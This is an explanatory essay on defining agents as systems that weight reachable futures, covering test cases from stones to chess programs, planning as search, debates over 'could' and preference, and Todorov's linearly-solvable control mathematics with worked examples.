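# Agents as systems that weight the futures they can reach, and where planning agency begins

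## The definition and the cases it has to sort

On one definition, an agent is a system that gives different weights to the futures it can reach, and so competes with other systems over which of those futures happens. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists apply the word "agent" to people, cells, companies and chess programs, and they disagree about what these have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* opens with the most general answer, that an agent is a being with the capacity to act, but this leaves open what separates acting from merely having effects. The weighted-futures definition is meant to draw that distinction. Under it, a system acts when events could go more than one way and its ranking of the possibilities affects which one happens.

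The definition has no standard statement, but related proposals from causal modelling, artificial intelligence and theoretical biology contain different combinations of its parts. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, comes closest. It describes an agent as a system that is free to choose between options, whose behaviour has consequences, and whose preferences about those consequences drive its behaviour. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) starts from living things and places the beginning of agency where an organism adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in light of possible futures. It also reports that researchers do not agree on the threshold at which a system that merely organises itself, or pursues a goal, becomes an agent.

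### The parts of the definition

One example can illustrate the vocabulary. Ann and Ben are sitting in a living room on a winter evening. The window is open and the room is cooling.

A state is a full description of the relevant part of the world at one moment, which here means whether the window is open and how warm the room is. How much detail is relevant depends on the task. In *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (3rd edition, 2023), David Poole and Alan Mackworth describe a thermostat's whole world with six states, one for each combination of the thermostat being off or heating and the room being cold, comfortable or hot.

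The definition first requires that more than one next state be possible. For example, the living room may be warmer or colder in ten minutes. This does not commit anyone to a view about free will, because MacDermott and colleagues allow that a decision may have causes and an observer may be able to predict it, as long as it could in some sense go either way.

The system must also be able to reach some of these possibilities. A reachable future is a state that some sequence of the system's available actions would lead to, according to a model. Ann can get to a warm room by shutting the window, but she cannot get to a summer evening. Which futures are reachable depends on the model used. If the radiator is broken and Ann does not know it, a warm room by way of the radiator is reachable according to her model but not according to the plumber's. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) defines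 reachable states more narrowly, as those that are one action away and that the agent's knowledge and resources allow it to examine.

A weight is a number attached to a possible future that makes the system more or less inclined to bring that future about. Ann's weights favour the warm room, perhaps by five to one, though she has never put a figure on it. The weights must be unequal. *A Formal Model for Adaptive Free Choice in Complex Systems* (2020) treats a choice with equal weights on every option as entirely random and a choice with a single option as entirely determined, so choosing in any richer sense has to lie between the two.

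A weight in this sense differs from a probability. The essay *Agency* tries out definitions on commuters in a city grid, and one version weights each route by the chance of completing it, so a gravel road with a high risk of punctures gets little weight. As the essay notes, this fails for a commuter who wants to reach a cabin at the end of the gravel road, because weighting by likelihood predicts where commuters tend to end up and leaves out where this one is trying to go. The likelihoods need a separate term, the undirected dynamics, which are how likely each next state would be if the system did not steer. For example, with the window open in January and Ann asleep, the room will almost certainly get colder.

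Finally, the weights compete with other influences, meaning that several influences bear on the same next state and push its probability in different directions. This implies no hostility or awareness. Ben wants fresh air and the wind is blowing in, and both affect what happens to the room. The two commuters who want the last open parking space are a purer case. *Agency* concludes from it that one person's power to achieve goals is so entangled with everyone else's intentions that only a whole society can have a score for agency. Under the definition by weighted futures, each driver is still an agent, and their rivalry is part of the explanation of who gets the space.

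Three more terms describe how a system affects what happens. If a draught slams the window shut, the room warms up just as if Ann had shut it. The draught has raw causal influence, which means that it affects what happens next without evaluating alternatives. A policy is a rule that fixes what a system does in each situation, such as "shut the window whenever the room feels cold", and Ann can follow it while her attention is on her book. Planning is comparing possible courses of action by their predicted consequences and acting on the comparison. Ann plans if she foresees that a shut window means a stuffy room by bedtime, considers opening the door to the heated hall instead, and gets up to do whichever looks better. Working out consequences before acting is also called lookahead. Poole and Mackworth classify agents by how far ahead they look, from a non-planning agent, which does not consider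 the future, through a "myopic" one that considers a single step, to planners with no fixed limit.

### Where a stone causes trouble

Suppose a leaf floating down a stream is equally likely to pass to the left or right of a certain spot. After a stone rolls into the stream, the leaf passes to the left seven times in ten. An observer can then say, without any mathematical error, that the stone gives the two futures different weights, 0.7 and 0.3.

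One reply is that the 0.7 already belongs to the baseline of undirected dynamics. Those dynamics are what would happen if the system did not steer, and a stone that does not steer still lies in the stream, so the stone adds nothing to the 0.7. This is correct, but it works only if we can already tell steering from lying there, and a definition of agency has to explain that difference.

Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, tries to define agency without goals or preferences. A system passes the test if it has at least two feasible policies that lead to measurably different futures outside it. A stone fails because it has only one feasible policy. Tsiokos also shows that the test can mislead when an outside schedule drives the system. A modeller who mistakes the schedule for the system's own choice will credit the system with one bit of control, enough to pick between two outcomes,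 when the correct value is zero. A sluice gate on a timer is an everyday example. The test also ignores how a system weights its futures, so even a device that chose between its two policies by tossing a coin would pass.

### Seven test cases

The stone is one of seven cases that any definition of this kind has to sort. Ordinary speakers do not call a stone an agent, and few people want to change that.

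A planet holds moons in orbit and throws comets off course. Its effects are far larger than any animal's, yet most people would not call it an agent, so they cannot be judging agency by the size of a system's influence. Opinion is divided about the Earth. *Forms of Agency in the Earth System* treats it as a candidate agent, based on the Gaia idea of the geoscientist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis. They described the Earth as a roughly self-regulating system that has stayed fit for life for billions of years as the sun has slowly grown brighter.

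A thermostat turns a heater on when the room is cold and off when it is hot. People say that it "wants" the room at 20 degrees, though most would say, if asked, that they do not mean this literally. Poole and Mackworth, in *Agents Situated in Environments*, hold that the thermostat does have preferences embedded in it, although it arguably does not know them and they are often really its designer's. López-Díaz and Gershenson count this last point against the thermostat, because its purpose comes from a user or designer, whereas the workings of a cell serve the cell's own continued existence.

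A bacterium can swim up a sugar gradient without knowing where the sugar is. It swims straight for a moment, tumbles into a random new direction, and swims again. It tumbles less often while the concentration is rising, so it drifts towards food. Most people would say it is looking for food, but many would hesitate to say it decides anything. MacDermott and colleagues include bacteria among goal-directed agents without arguing for it.

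A rat acting from habit is hard to classify. Consider a rat that has pressed a lever for food pellets so many hundreds of times that the sight of the lever now triggers the press. It relies on a cached value, a score for the action learned from past results, and does not look ahead to the pellet. Nearly everyone would call the rat an agent, but it is unclear whether this press is an exercise of its agency, since the same rat may plan ahead on other occasions.

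A chess program that searches goes through the legal moves, the possible replies and its own answers to those, scores the positions at the end of each line, and plays the move with the best prospects. By the definition above, it plans. People say that it is "after the queen", yet many of them would also call it a tool. In the forum discussion *What is an agent in reductionist materialism?*, one contributor defends saying that the program "wants" to win, because this assumption lets an observer rule out obviously bad moves and so predict it better. The wiki page *Comparison of terms related to agency* lists a chess algorithm that only searches as a test case, alongside a bottle cap, a plant and a thermostat. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts explicit planning with a chess-playing neural network that proposes a move instantly, but still classes the network's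 learned behaviour as a form of implicit planning.

The last case is a person with a travel plan, who saves money all winter, books a train in spring and packs in July. No one disputes this case. Poole and Mackworth use a similar one to distinguish people, who can act for a goal many months away, from dogs, who plausibly cannot.

No single scale from "less" to "more" agency will put all seven cases in an order that everybody accepts, as the bacterium and the chess program show. The bacterium has something at stake, since it starves if it swims the wrong way, but it doesn't plan. The chess program plans more thoroughly than any person but has nothing at stake. Someone who thinks of agency as self-maintenance will rank the bacterium higher, while someone who thinks of it as deliberation will favor the program.

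### Broad and narrow usage

In the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth define an agent as something that acts in an environment. Their examples are a person, a robot, a dog, a worm, the wind, gravity, a lamp and a computer program that buys and sells. The second edition's *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control* omits wind and gravity from the list. The third edition's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* still mentions wind and rain eroding a landscape as agents, though arguably not computational ones.

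Poole and Mackworth then divide this broad class of agents in two. Purposive agents prefer some states of the world to others and act to achieve the ones they prefer. Everything else is "nature", which would include the stone and the planet. A purposive agent is very nearly a system that weights reachable futures, with "preferences" in place of "weights". Poole and Mackworth treat purposiveness as a modelling assumption that may or may not suit the application, rather than a discovery about the world. A drug-sniffing dog is worth modelling as purposive, while for another dog it may be enough to model it as part of nature.

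Other writers apply the word to far fewer things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, agency in a very broad sense is "virtually everywhere", because things that enter into causal relations act on one another, but philosophers usually mean the performance of intentional actions. Weissman, in *Agency*, grants that fire and wind control things but denies that they are agents, since their effects involve no intention, inhibition, credit or blame. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) cites the biologist Michael Levin's argument that even memories can count as agents as one extreme. It adopts a definition near the opposite extreme, under which an agent must represent possible courses of action, assess their consequences and select accordingly, as a robot taxi does if it scores routes for time, cost and comfort before setting off.

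The wiki entry *Agent*, by Kaj_Sotala, Alex_Altair and Ruby, uses the word in both senses. It begins with a being that has beliefs and a utility function (a score for every outcome) and takes the action that maximises that score. It then widens the term to anything an observer can view as perceiving through sensors and acting through actuators, which would cover the thermostat.

### Two ways for a definition to fail

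If a definition counts stones, planets and people as agents, learning that something is an agent tells us only that it exists and has effects. Definitions that mention goals run this risk because goals are easy to ascribe. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, then points out that every system with outputs fits some goal. A broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees behaves as if its goal were 20 degrees, and a rock as if its goal were to convince all observers that it is a rock. Requiring stability does not help much, because a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all show stable or recurrent behaviour, as López-Díaz and Gershenson observe. A commenter on *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* checks each new definition by asking whether it would make a black hole an agent.

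The usual remedy is to add requirements, but adding too many excludes clear cases of agency. The standard philosophical theory explains agency through desires, beliefs and intentions. Donald Davidson, one of its founders, thought that only creatures with language could have these, which would exclude rats as well as bacteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objections that the theory is too demanding for simple organisms and that much human action can be explained without mental representations. A driver who changes gear while talking is acting, but a definition that required deliberate comparison of alternatives would exclude this. One solution is to treat the theory as an account of intentional agency only and to allow more basic kinds, including a "minimal agency" without planning.

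The seven cases are not equally decisive tests of a definition. A definition fails if it counts the stone as an agent or the traveller as a non-agent. Whether the bacterium is an agent is disputed, so a definition needs an argument for either including or excluding it.

### Defining, detecting and drawing a line

Disputes about agency often confuse what agency is with how to detect it. A test can be useful before anyone has a definition. People used thermometers long before physicists worked out what temperature is. *Agents and Devices* (2018) offers such a test for agency. It compares two explanations of a system's movements, one in terms of instantaneous reactions and one in terms of a goal. The test classifies a system that runs in circles for 25 steps as a device, because simple reactions account for its movements. It classifies a system that takes 66 steps to reach a blue balloon as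 an agent, even though the fastest path has 36, because the balloon is hard to reach. Such a test can still misjudge some cases. For example, it would not distinguish a traveller asleep on a train from luggage, because both move only with the train.

A third question is where to draw the line for a given purpose. A court wants to know whom it can blame, an engineer wants the simplest model that predicts the machine, and a biologist may want a category that includes every living cell. Each could reasonably put the thermostat or the bacterium on a different side, as Poole and Mackworth do with their dogs, without disagreeing about how any of these systems works. It does not follow that every line is equally good. There may still be a real difference between systems that evaluate alternatives and systems that merely have effects, and anyone who defines agents by weighted futures is claiming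 that there is.

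## Choice as a computation over reachable futures

One proposal is that an agent is a process that computes which futures it can reach, ranks them and acts on the ranking. A stone can change the path of a leaf, but it does not evaluate alternatives in this way. The proposal grew out of artificial intelligence, where programmers who wanted machines to choose among actions had to specify what choosing involves. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, already required that an intelligent program be able to show that it has alternatives while admitting that it is deterministic, meaning that its present state and inputs fix everything it does next.

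### A small search, worked by hand

In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky begins with the simplest planning programs. Such a program receives a start state, a goal state and a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. In forward search, the program keeps a growing collection of states to which it has found a path from the start. If the goal enters the collection, the program has a plan.

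Suppose Ann's living room is getting cold. The window is open, the door to the heated hall is locked, and the key is on a shelf. Ann has three actions: shut the window, take the key, and open the door, which requires the key. To keep the search small, assume she cannot undo any of them. According to her model, the room will be warm by bedtime if the window is shut or the door is open, and fresh only if the window stays open. She prefers a warm, fresh room to a warm, stuffy one, and either of those to a cold, fresh one.

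| State | Window | Key | Door | Room by bedtime | Actions that lead there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | open | on shelf | locked | cold, fresh | none |
| A | shut | on shelf | locked | warm, stuffy | shut window |
| B | open | in hand | locked | cold, fresh | take key |
| C | shut | in hand | locked | warm, stuffy | take key, shut window |
| D | open | in hand | open | warm, fresh | take key, open door |
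| E | shut | in hand | open | warm, stuffy | take key, open door, shut window |

The first round of the search tries each action from the start and finds A and B, since trying the door without the key changes nothing. The second round tries each action from A and B and finds C and D. D is what Ann wants, so the search can stop, and she gets up to take the key. A third round would have added E, leaving no new states to find. The two other combinations, with the door open and the key still on the shelf, never enter the collection because no sequence of actions leads to them.

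The search assumes that Ann's actions are reachable by default, because without them it would have nowhere to start. It also assumes that reachability carries along chains of consequences. Because B is reachable from the start and D is reachable from B, D is reachable from the start. In Yudkowsky's example, you can throw a rock, and a thrown rock will break a window, so you can break a window. State B is no better than the start in itself, and Ann bothers with the key only because D can be reached from B.

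A clever search skips some states. Yudkowsky describes a puzzle with three boards of 24 squares, at least one of which the player must cover with 12 dominoes. If the player colours the squares in a suitable pattern, every domino covers one grey and one yellow square, so a board with unequal numbers of the two colours cannot be covered and the player can rule it out without trying any arrangements. One reader asked in response whether a slow, exhaustive program would then have more options than a fast one that skips most of them. The reader suggested describing the space of states separately from the algorithm that searches it. Reachability then does not depend on how much of the space a program searches, so Ann could reach E even though her search stopped at D.

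### "Could" from the inside

Yudkowsky's main claim is that the word "could" expresses what this label feels like to the system that applies it. When a person's mental search marks a state as reachable, the person doesn't notice the label, and it simply seems to them that they can get there. He argues that possibility, like probability, belongs to a person's model of the world and not to the world itself. A coin that has landed under someone's hand is already heads or tails, and the 50 per cent probability of heads describes the observer's ignorance. He challenges readers to say what physically distinguishes a table with three apples that could hold a fourth from one that could not. A commenter answered with a table wired to explode if anyone added weight. That is a real physical difference, but it bears on what "could" happen only once we suppose that someone adds an apple.

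In full, the claim is "I could reach state X by taking action Y, if I wanted". Someone standing on a cliff can truly say "I could jump", because jumping is on the list of actions and the search includes its outcome, even though it may be physically impossible that this person will jump because their preferences will certainly rule it out. McCarthy (2000) summarizes this as "I can, but I won't". Yudkowsky warns against confusing this "could" with the one that only expresses uncertainty. "I could have a heart attack at any time" does not mean that I could have one whenever I wanted.

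A search of this kind must work out what would follow from taking each action, including those it will not take. It cannot compare D with A otherwise, and it has no answer to output until it has finished comparing them. Blum and Blum (2022) also base their account of free will on the fact that computation takes time. They apply it to a robot in a deterministic world such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules.

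An agent can predict its own choice and still have other options. Ann may know from long experience that she will end up opening the door, but shutting the window is still one of the options in her search. *Initial Thoughts on Dissolving "Couldness"* explores the idea that "could" means only that an agent does not yet know its own choice. It argues that no subroutine can correctly announce every program's choice in advance, because a programmer could make a program do the opposite of whatever its subroutine announces. The author noted that they did not endorse the argument, and a commenter pointed out that it rules out only a method that works for all algorithms, while many particular algorithms are easy to predict.

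### Choice machines and situation-action machines

The computer scientist Gary Drescher calls a system that works this way a choice machine. In his talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), he defines choice as selecting an action according to how desirable things would be if the system took it. He contrasts choice machines with situation-action machines, which follow rules of the form "in situation X, do A". A speaker quoted by ArtsJournal compares a situation-action machine to a person who carries a list of rules in their wallet, consults it for every important decision, and follows it without knowing why.

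In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2002) uses an animal protecting its eyes to distinguish reflex from choice. An animal that blinks by reflex protects its eyes without choosing to. It would be choosing if it weighed the advantages of going through some bushes against the danger of getting hit in the eye. By this standard, most of what people do is not choice either, because practice replaces comparison with automatic response.

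McCarthy also writes the idea as a formula. Let *Result(a, s)* be the situation that follows if the actor takes action *a* in situation *s*. For two actions,

*Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the actor prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise.*

His example is greedy John, who prefers more money to less and can take an action that leaves him with two million dollars or one that leaves him with one million. The *Result* function specifies where each action leads but not which one John will take, so on its own it describes a world with open alternatives. *Choose* then determines which action he takes. A deterministic process thus contains and uses a non-deterministic theory of its own options. The situations in that theory are simplified descriptions, not full states of the world.

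Experimenters could also test the view's predictions. McCarthy imagines an ape with a lever that pushes a treat off a shelf to the left or the right. The treat then bounces off six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. Each baffle can be set one of two ways, giving 64 combinations. If an ape trained on 32 of them could succeed on the other 32 without further trial and error, he thinks it would be reasonable to conclude that it was predicting the bounces.

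### The fruit and the cliff

Drescher's case for choice in a deterministic world starts from a computer simulation. The program specifies how the simulated world begins and how to calculate each later moment, so given the program, nothing in that world could have gone differently. An agent in this world stands between some fruit and a cliff. It computes that moving right would get it the fruit and moving left would send it over the edge. It values the fruit and disvalues the fall, so it moves right.

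If choosing is a process, determinism gives no reason to doubt that the process takes place. Drescher argues that an agent really chooses even if its program settled the outcome from the start, just as a computer really adds up a list of numbers even though the sum was settled too. In a passage quoted in Tom Clark's 2006 review of Drescher's book *Good and Real*, he makes the same point about a motor, which really does exert force even if its turning was inevitable.

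Determinism doesn't make choosing pointless either. The agent never moves left, partly because it reasons about what would happen if it did. A second agent that reasoned "the future is fixed, so it makes no difference what I do" would have no reason to avoid the cliff, and a third that moved at random would go over it about half the time. Drescher concludes that anyone designing agents to achieve goals would make them choice machines, and that natural selection in a rich enough world would tend to produce them too.

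This does not refute the view that a real choice requires more than one physically possible outcome. Several readers of *Possibility and Could-ness* held that view, and one proposed dropping the word "choice", as chemists dropped "phlogiston". But a definition of agency requires only that the computation happens, whatever it is called, and that systems that carry it out behave differently from systems that don't.

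### The charge of circularity

Yudkowsky had set out to explain "could" without using words such as "can" or "possible". A commenter, Joseph Knecht, objected that he had failed, because "reachable" just means "possible to reach". Explaining that possibility by another search starts a regress. If the regress ends in something built into the system, then that built-in thing is what possibility really is, and the search has explained nothing.

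Yudkowsky answered by replacing "reachable" with the nonsense word "fizzbin" and giving a rule for applying it. The program labels every action on its list fizzbin, then gives the same label to the reliable consequences of anything already labeled. If the goal gets the label, the program outputs the actions on the path that led to it. Transistors can carry out this rule, and it does not mention possibility. Knecht replied that the rule still separates states that are possible to label from states that are not. But another participant pointed out that a deterministic program produces only states that get the label and states that do not. In Ann's case, the regress ends harmlessly at her list of three actions.

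This answers the objection as it applies to how the program works, but it does not explain what makes a label correct. Ann is right to label D reachable only if the hall would warm the room if she opened the door. If she never opens it, this is a claim about something that never happens. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the procedure requires "surgery" on a causal model, in which the program sets one variable by fiat and computes what follows.

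McCarthy and Hayes had already defined this surgery exactly. They treat the world as a set of parts that send one another signals. To find out what one part can do, they replace its outgoing signals with others of their choosing. The part can bring about a condition if some sequence of replacement signals would eventually produce it.

Their example has three parts, each with a number as its state, and all three numbers start at 0. The second part's number changes by the rule

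*a₂(t + 1) = a₂(t) + s₁(t) + 2s₃(t),*

where *s₁* and *s₃* are the signals from the first and third parts. The first part sends a 2 at the first step and a 1 at every step after that. The third part always sends 0. The second part's number therefore runs 0, 2, 3, 4 and so on, and is never 1. Yet the first part can make it 1: disconnect that part, send a 1 at the first step instead of a 2, and the sum is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. The third part cannot do this. With the first part working normally, the number jumps to 2 if the third part sends 0 and to 4 if it sends 1, and it never comes down again. "This can happen" and "this never will" are both true of the same deterministic system, and anyone can check them by arithmetic.

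The example also helps answer another of Knecht's complaints, that in a deterministic world "if I wanted" is as false as "if 1 = 2", so anything would follow from it. Disconnecting a signal line produces a new system with definite behaviour, whereas no such operation could make 1 equal 2.

The drawback is that the answer depends on where one makes the cut. If McCarthy and Hayes disconnect a man at his joints, he can jump over a building, since some motion of his joints would take him over it. If they cut where nerve signals reach his muscles, he cannot jump over the building but can ride a unicycle, whether or not he has ever learned. If they cut further in, at an imagined "organ of will", he cannot dial the President's private number because he does not know it. They conclude that no single notion of "can" is best and that people use several, sometimes in one sentence. The answer also depends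 on how the observer divides the world into parts. They imagine a Martian who treats all the heads in a room as one object and all the bodies as another. But they argue that very few systems divide neatly in two different ways, and that the ordinary division into people and things therefore has a privileged status.

### Which "would"?

In 2009 Anna Salamon named systems of this type "could/should agents". Such an agent is an algorithm that has a list of alternatives *a₁, …, aₙ* and an expected payoff *U(aᵢ)* for each, and takes the alternative with the highest payoff. The list records what the agent "could" do, the payoffs represent what "would" happen, and comparing them determines what it "should" do. One advantage of this design is that it can save computation. A chess program can analyze just the position it faces, whereas a designer who built in the best response to every position would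 have to work them all out beforehand.

Salamon stressed that the definition does not explain why these agents succeed. A robot that listed "walk through the wall" as an alternative with a payoff of 100 would satisfy the definition but keep walking into the wall. The payoffs have to be right in some sense, yet all but one of them describe the results of actions the agent will not take.

Drescher admits that he has no theory of this "would", and his own examples show that the best action can depend on how it is interpreted. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers you a transparent box containing a thousand dollars and a sealed box, and you may take either the sealed box alone or both. The predictor has already put a million dollars in the sealed box if it foresaw that you would take only that one, and otherwise has left it empty. If you hold the contents fixed while you compare your two actions,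 taking both boxes always gets you a thousand dollars more. If you reason that the prediction would have matched whatever you did, taking one box gets you a million and taking both gets you a thousand. Drescher favours the second method and concludes from it that an agent can have a choice about the past. He argues that in a deterministic universe, you have a choice about whether the universe a billion years ago was in a state that would lead to your raising your hand now, although you can neither change nor cause that state.

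The two methods agree in everyday cases such as Ann's. Both involve comparing alternatives, so their disagreement in other cases is consistent with the claim that agents compare alternatives. But the disagreement means that a full account of choice needs a theory of "would" as well as a search procedure.

### Why a planet does not prefer its orbit

A participant in the online discussion of Salamon's proposal could not see what her definition excluded. The laws governing a planet fix where it would go if other bodies had different positions or masses, so the planet seems to embody a "could". Physicists can also describe its motion as minimising a quantity, so it seems to embody a "should". A person's choices are no less determined than an orbit, so determinism does not explain why the planet has no preference for its orbit.

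The participant suggested free energy as the quantity. For orbits a better candidate is what physicists call the action, which has nothing to do with action in the ordinary sense. For a body that travels between two points in a given time, the action is

*S = ∫ (T − V) dt,*

where *T* is kinetic energy and *V* potential energy. The body follows a path for which small changes leave *S* the same to a first approximation. Over a short stretch of orbit the path gives the least possible *S*, although over longer stretches it need not.

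Vladimir Nesov, another participant, replied that one can write the same motion as the maximum or minimum of many different functions, and that nothing singles out one of them as the planet's preference. It is easy to construct such a function. Take the path *x\*(t)* that the planet actually follows, and score every conceivable path *x(t)* by

*F = −∫ |x(t) − x\*(t)|² dt.*

The actual path scores 0 and every other path scores less, so the planet "maximises" *F*. The same construction works for a falling stone or a drifting leaf, so maximising something is not evidence of preference. Nesov added that watching the planet would not rule out that it wants to be a whale, since a planet that wanted this but could not achieve it would follow the same orbit.

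His other argument was that preference has to allow for failure. A system with a preference tries to make some score high and may fail. If a planet hits the Earth, we cannot infer from the impact that it preferred to. Ann still prefers a warm, fresh room after she discovers that the key is missing. She would use a spare key if Ben found one, and knowing her preference lets Ben work out what would help her. The action principle does not allow for failure, because a planet always follows the path that the laws prescribe for it.

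Nesov's reply shows that it does not follow from a planet's motion minimising a quantity that the planet has a preference. The reply does not prove that the planet has none, and it applies to people too, since their bodies obey the same physics and their movements also maximise countless functions. Something other than outward behaviour must therefore single out a person's preference, and the natural candidate is the internal process that evaluates alternatives. Nesov's own example supports this, because someone in 3000 BC who has just died can affect the world no more than a tree can, and the two differ mainly in their internal structure.

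But when another participant asked Nesov whether he disputed that a human brain carries out such a computation and a rock does not, he replied that his concern was more that he couldn't make the judgement precise. People use their own brains to interpret what they see and so tell agents from non-agents, and he wanted a theory that would explain what separates the two. The worry is that a rock constantly exchanges heat and electrons with its surroundings, and an observer with a contrived enough code could interpret those exchanges as a search.

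The participant who had raised the planet objection offered a partial answer to this. Describing the rock as a general computer requires the ordinary physical description plus a large amount of arbitrary coding, so it is always longer than the physical description alone. Describing a chess program's search, by contrast, makes its moves easier to predict. This gives a reason to treat the two differently, but it does not settle how much an interpretation must simplify before the system counts as an agent. Nesov suspected that attempts to read preferences into a rock would give different results depending on the starting assumptions, while the structure of a human being might lead many different assumptions to the same result, but he had no procedure for testing this.

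## The mathematics of weighting and contesting the next state

Ann's search ended with one best action, but the definition of an agent by weighted futures requires only that a system make some futures more likely than they would otherwise be. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems towards goals, has an exact version of this idea. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) describes problems in which an agent changes the probabilities of what happens next and is penalized for doing so. Todorov had introduced these problems in 2006, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, to make control problems quicker to solve, not as a theory of agency.

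### Tilting the undirected dynamics

Let *s* be the present state and *s′* a possible next state. The undirected dynamics are the probabilities *p(s′|s)* of going from *s* to *s′* without steering, and the steered probabilities are *u(s′|s)*. Most models of choice give the agent a list of actions such as "go left" and "go right". Todorov lets the agent set *u* directly, because an action is defined by the probabilities it produces.

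The best way to steer is to multiply each undirected probability by a weight *z*:

*u(s′|s) = p(s′|s) z(s′) / Σ p(s″|s) z(s″)*

The sum Σ runs over all possible next states *s″*. Dividing by it makes the steered probabilities add up to 1. Only the ratios between weights matter, so doubling every weight leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The weights depend on costs. Each state has a cost *q(s)*, which is higher the less desirable the state is, and its weight is

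*z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ p(s′|s) z(s′).*

Here exp(−*q*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power −*q*. A cost of 0 gives 1, a cost of 1 gives 0.37 and a cost of 3 gives 0.05. The sum is the average weight of the states that follow *s* under the undirected dynamics. A state therefore has a low weight if it is costly or tends to lead to costly states. Nothing follows a final state, so its weight is just exp(−*q*), and the weights of earlier states can be calculated backwards from there.

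The agent also pays for departing from the undirected dynamics. The price is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

*KL(u‖p) = Σ u(s′|s) ln[u(s′|s) / p(s′|s)].*

The penalty for steering is zero if the agent leaves the probabilities of the next state alone. Making a fair coin land heads for certain carries a penalty of ln 2, or 0.69, while raising the chance of heads to 0.73 carries a penalty of only 0.11. The agent tries to minimise the expected penalties of the states it passes through plus the penalty for steering.

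The weighting formula follows from this in a few lines. Let *v(s′)* = −ln *z(s′)*, which is the lowest total cost the agent can expect from *s′* onwards. In state *s* it has to choose *u* to minimise

*Σ u(s′|s) [ln(u(s′|s)/p(s′|s)) + v(s′)] = Σ u(s′|s) ln[u(s′|s) / (p(s′|s) z(s′))].*

Dividing the products *p(s′|s) z(s′)* by their sum makes them add up to 1 and changes the right-hand side only by a constant. The result is the divergence between *u* and the normalized products, which is smallest when the two are equal, so the best *u* is the weighted distribution given above. A different penalty for steering would lead to a different formula.

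Weighting cannot make a future with *p* = 0 possible, because zero times any weight is zero. Ann cannot bring about a summer evening in January, for example, however heavily she weights it. The penalty for giving such a future any probability would also be infinite, since its formula divides by *p*. Todorov requires *u* to be zero wherever *p* is zero, and notes that this stops the agent from jumping straight to its goal or doing what is physically impossible.

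Under the same rule, as Dvijotham and Todorov (2012) note in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, the controller can accomplish only what could also happen by chance, however small the probability. This is reasonable for Ann's window, which might blow shut, but the key to the hall door will not move from its shelf to her hand by itself. A modeller could give that event a probability of one in a million, but then the penalty for making sure of it would be ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, which is absurd for picking up a key. Todorov considers the requirement a significant limitation. One remedy in the 2012 paper is to base *p* on the effort that each action takes, so that easy actions have high probabilities. But *p* then no longer describes what would happen if Ann did not steer.

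### A worked example

A driver at a junction *S* is equally likely to take road *A* or road *B* if she does not steer. Road *A* costs 0 and leads to a state, perhaps a toll bridge, that costs 3. Road *B* costs 1 and leads to a state that costs 0.

Suppose first that her weights cover only one step. The weight of *A* is exp(0) = 1 and the weight of *B* is exp(−1) = 0.37. The undirected probabilities are equal and cancel out, so she takes *A* with probability 1/(1 + 0.37) = 0.73. Todorov gets the same numbers in a coin example, where heads has a cost of 1, tails has a cost of 0, and the best bias gives heads a probability of 0.27.

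When the weights cover both steps, the weight of *A* is exp(0) × exp(−3) = 0.05 and the weight of *B* is exp(−1) × exp(0) = 0.37. The probability of *A* falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.37) = 0.12. The table compares these two ways of steering with not steering and with always taking *B*.

| Way of steering | Chance of *A* | Expected cost of states | Price of steering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
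| One-step weights | 0.73 | 2.46 | 0.11 | 2.57 |
| Two-step weights | 0.12 | 1.24 | 0.33 | 1.57 |
| Always *B* | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.69 |

With one-step weights the driver does worse than if she had left the choice to chance, because she pays to steer towards the toll. Always taking *B* avoids the toll, but the last bit of certainty adds more to her steering cost than it saves in expected tolls.

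The two-step result also follows from weighting whole journeys. Each journey's weight is its undirected probability multiplied by exp(−total cost). The journey through *A* has a weight of 0.5 × exp(−3) = 0.025, and the journey through *B* has a weight of 0.5 × exp(−1) = 0.184. The share of *A* is 0.025/(0.025 + 0.184), again 0.12. *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2010) gives the general formula for journeys of any length. Steering optimally one step at a time is therefore equivalent to weighting entire futures, as the definition of an agent requires.

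If the driver cared more about the costs, she would steer harder. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of weighting but multiplies the value of each outcome by a number *k*, the "optimizing power". For the driver, *k* = 0 leaves the odds even, *k* = 1 gives *A* the 0.12 chance above, *k* = 3 gives it 0.0025, and *k* = 10 gives it about two in a billion. Dvijotham and Todorov likewise show that scaling up the costs brings back ordinary choice, in which the agent takes the best option. Cross and colleagues treat exponential weighting as only one kind of optimizer. Their general definition requires that zero power change nothing, that more power never lower the expected value of the target, and that unlimited power concentrate the probability on the highest values.

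An agent with preferences may also have no reason to steer. In one of Todorov's examples, an agent walks through a network towards a goal. At one point two routes are equally good, so its best choice is to follow the undirected dynamics, which carries no penalty. Someone who watched it only there would see no sign of a goal. At another point only one direction is good, and the agent incurs a penalty of 0.6 for steering that way.

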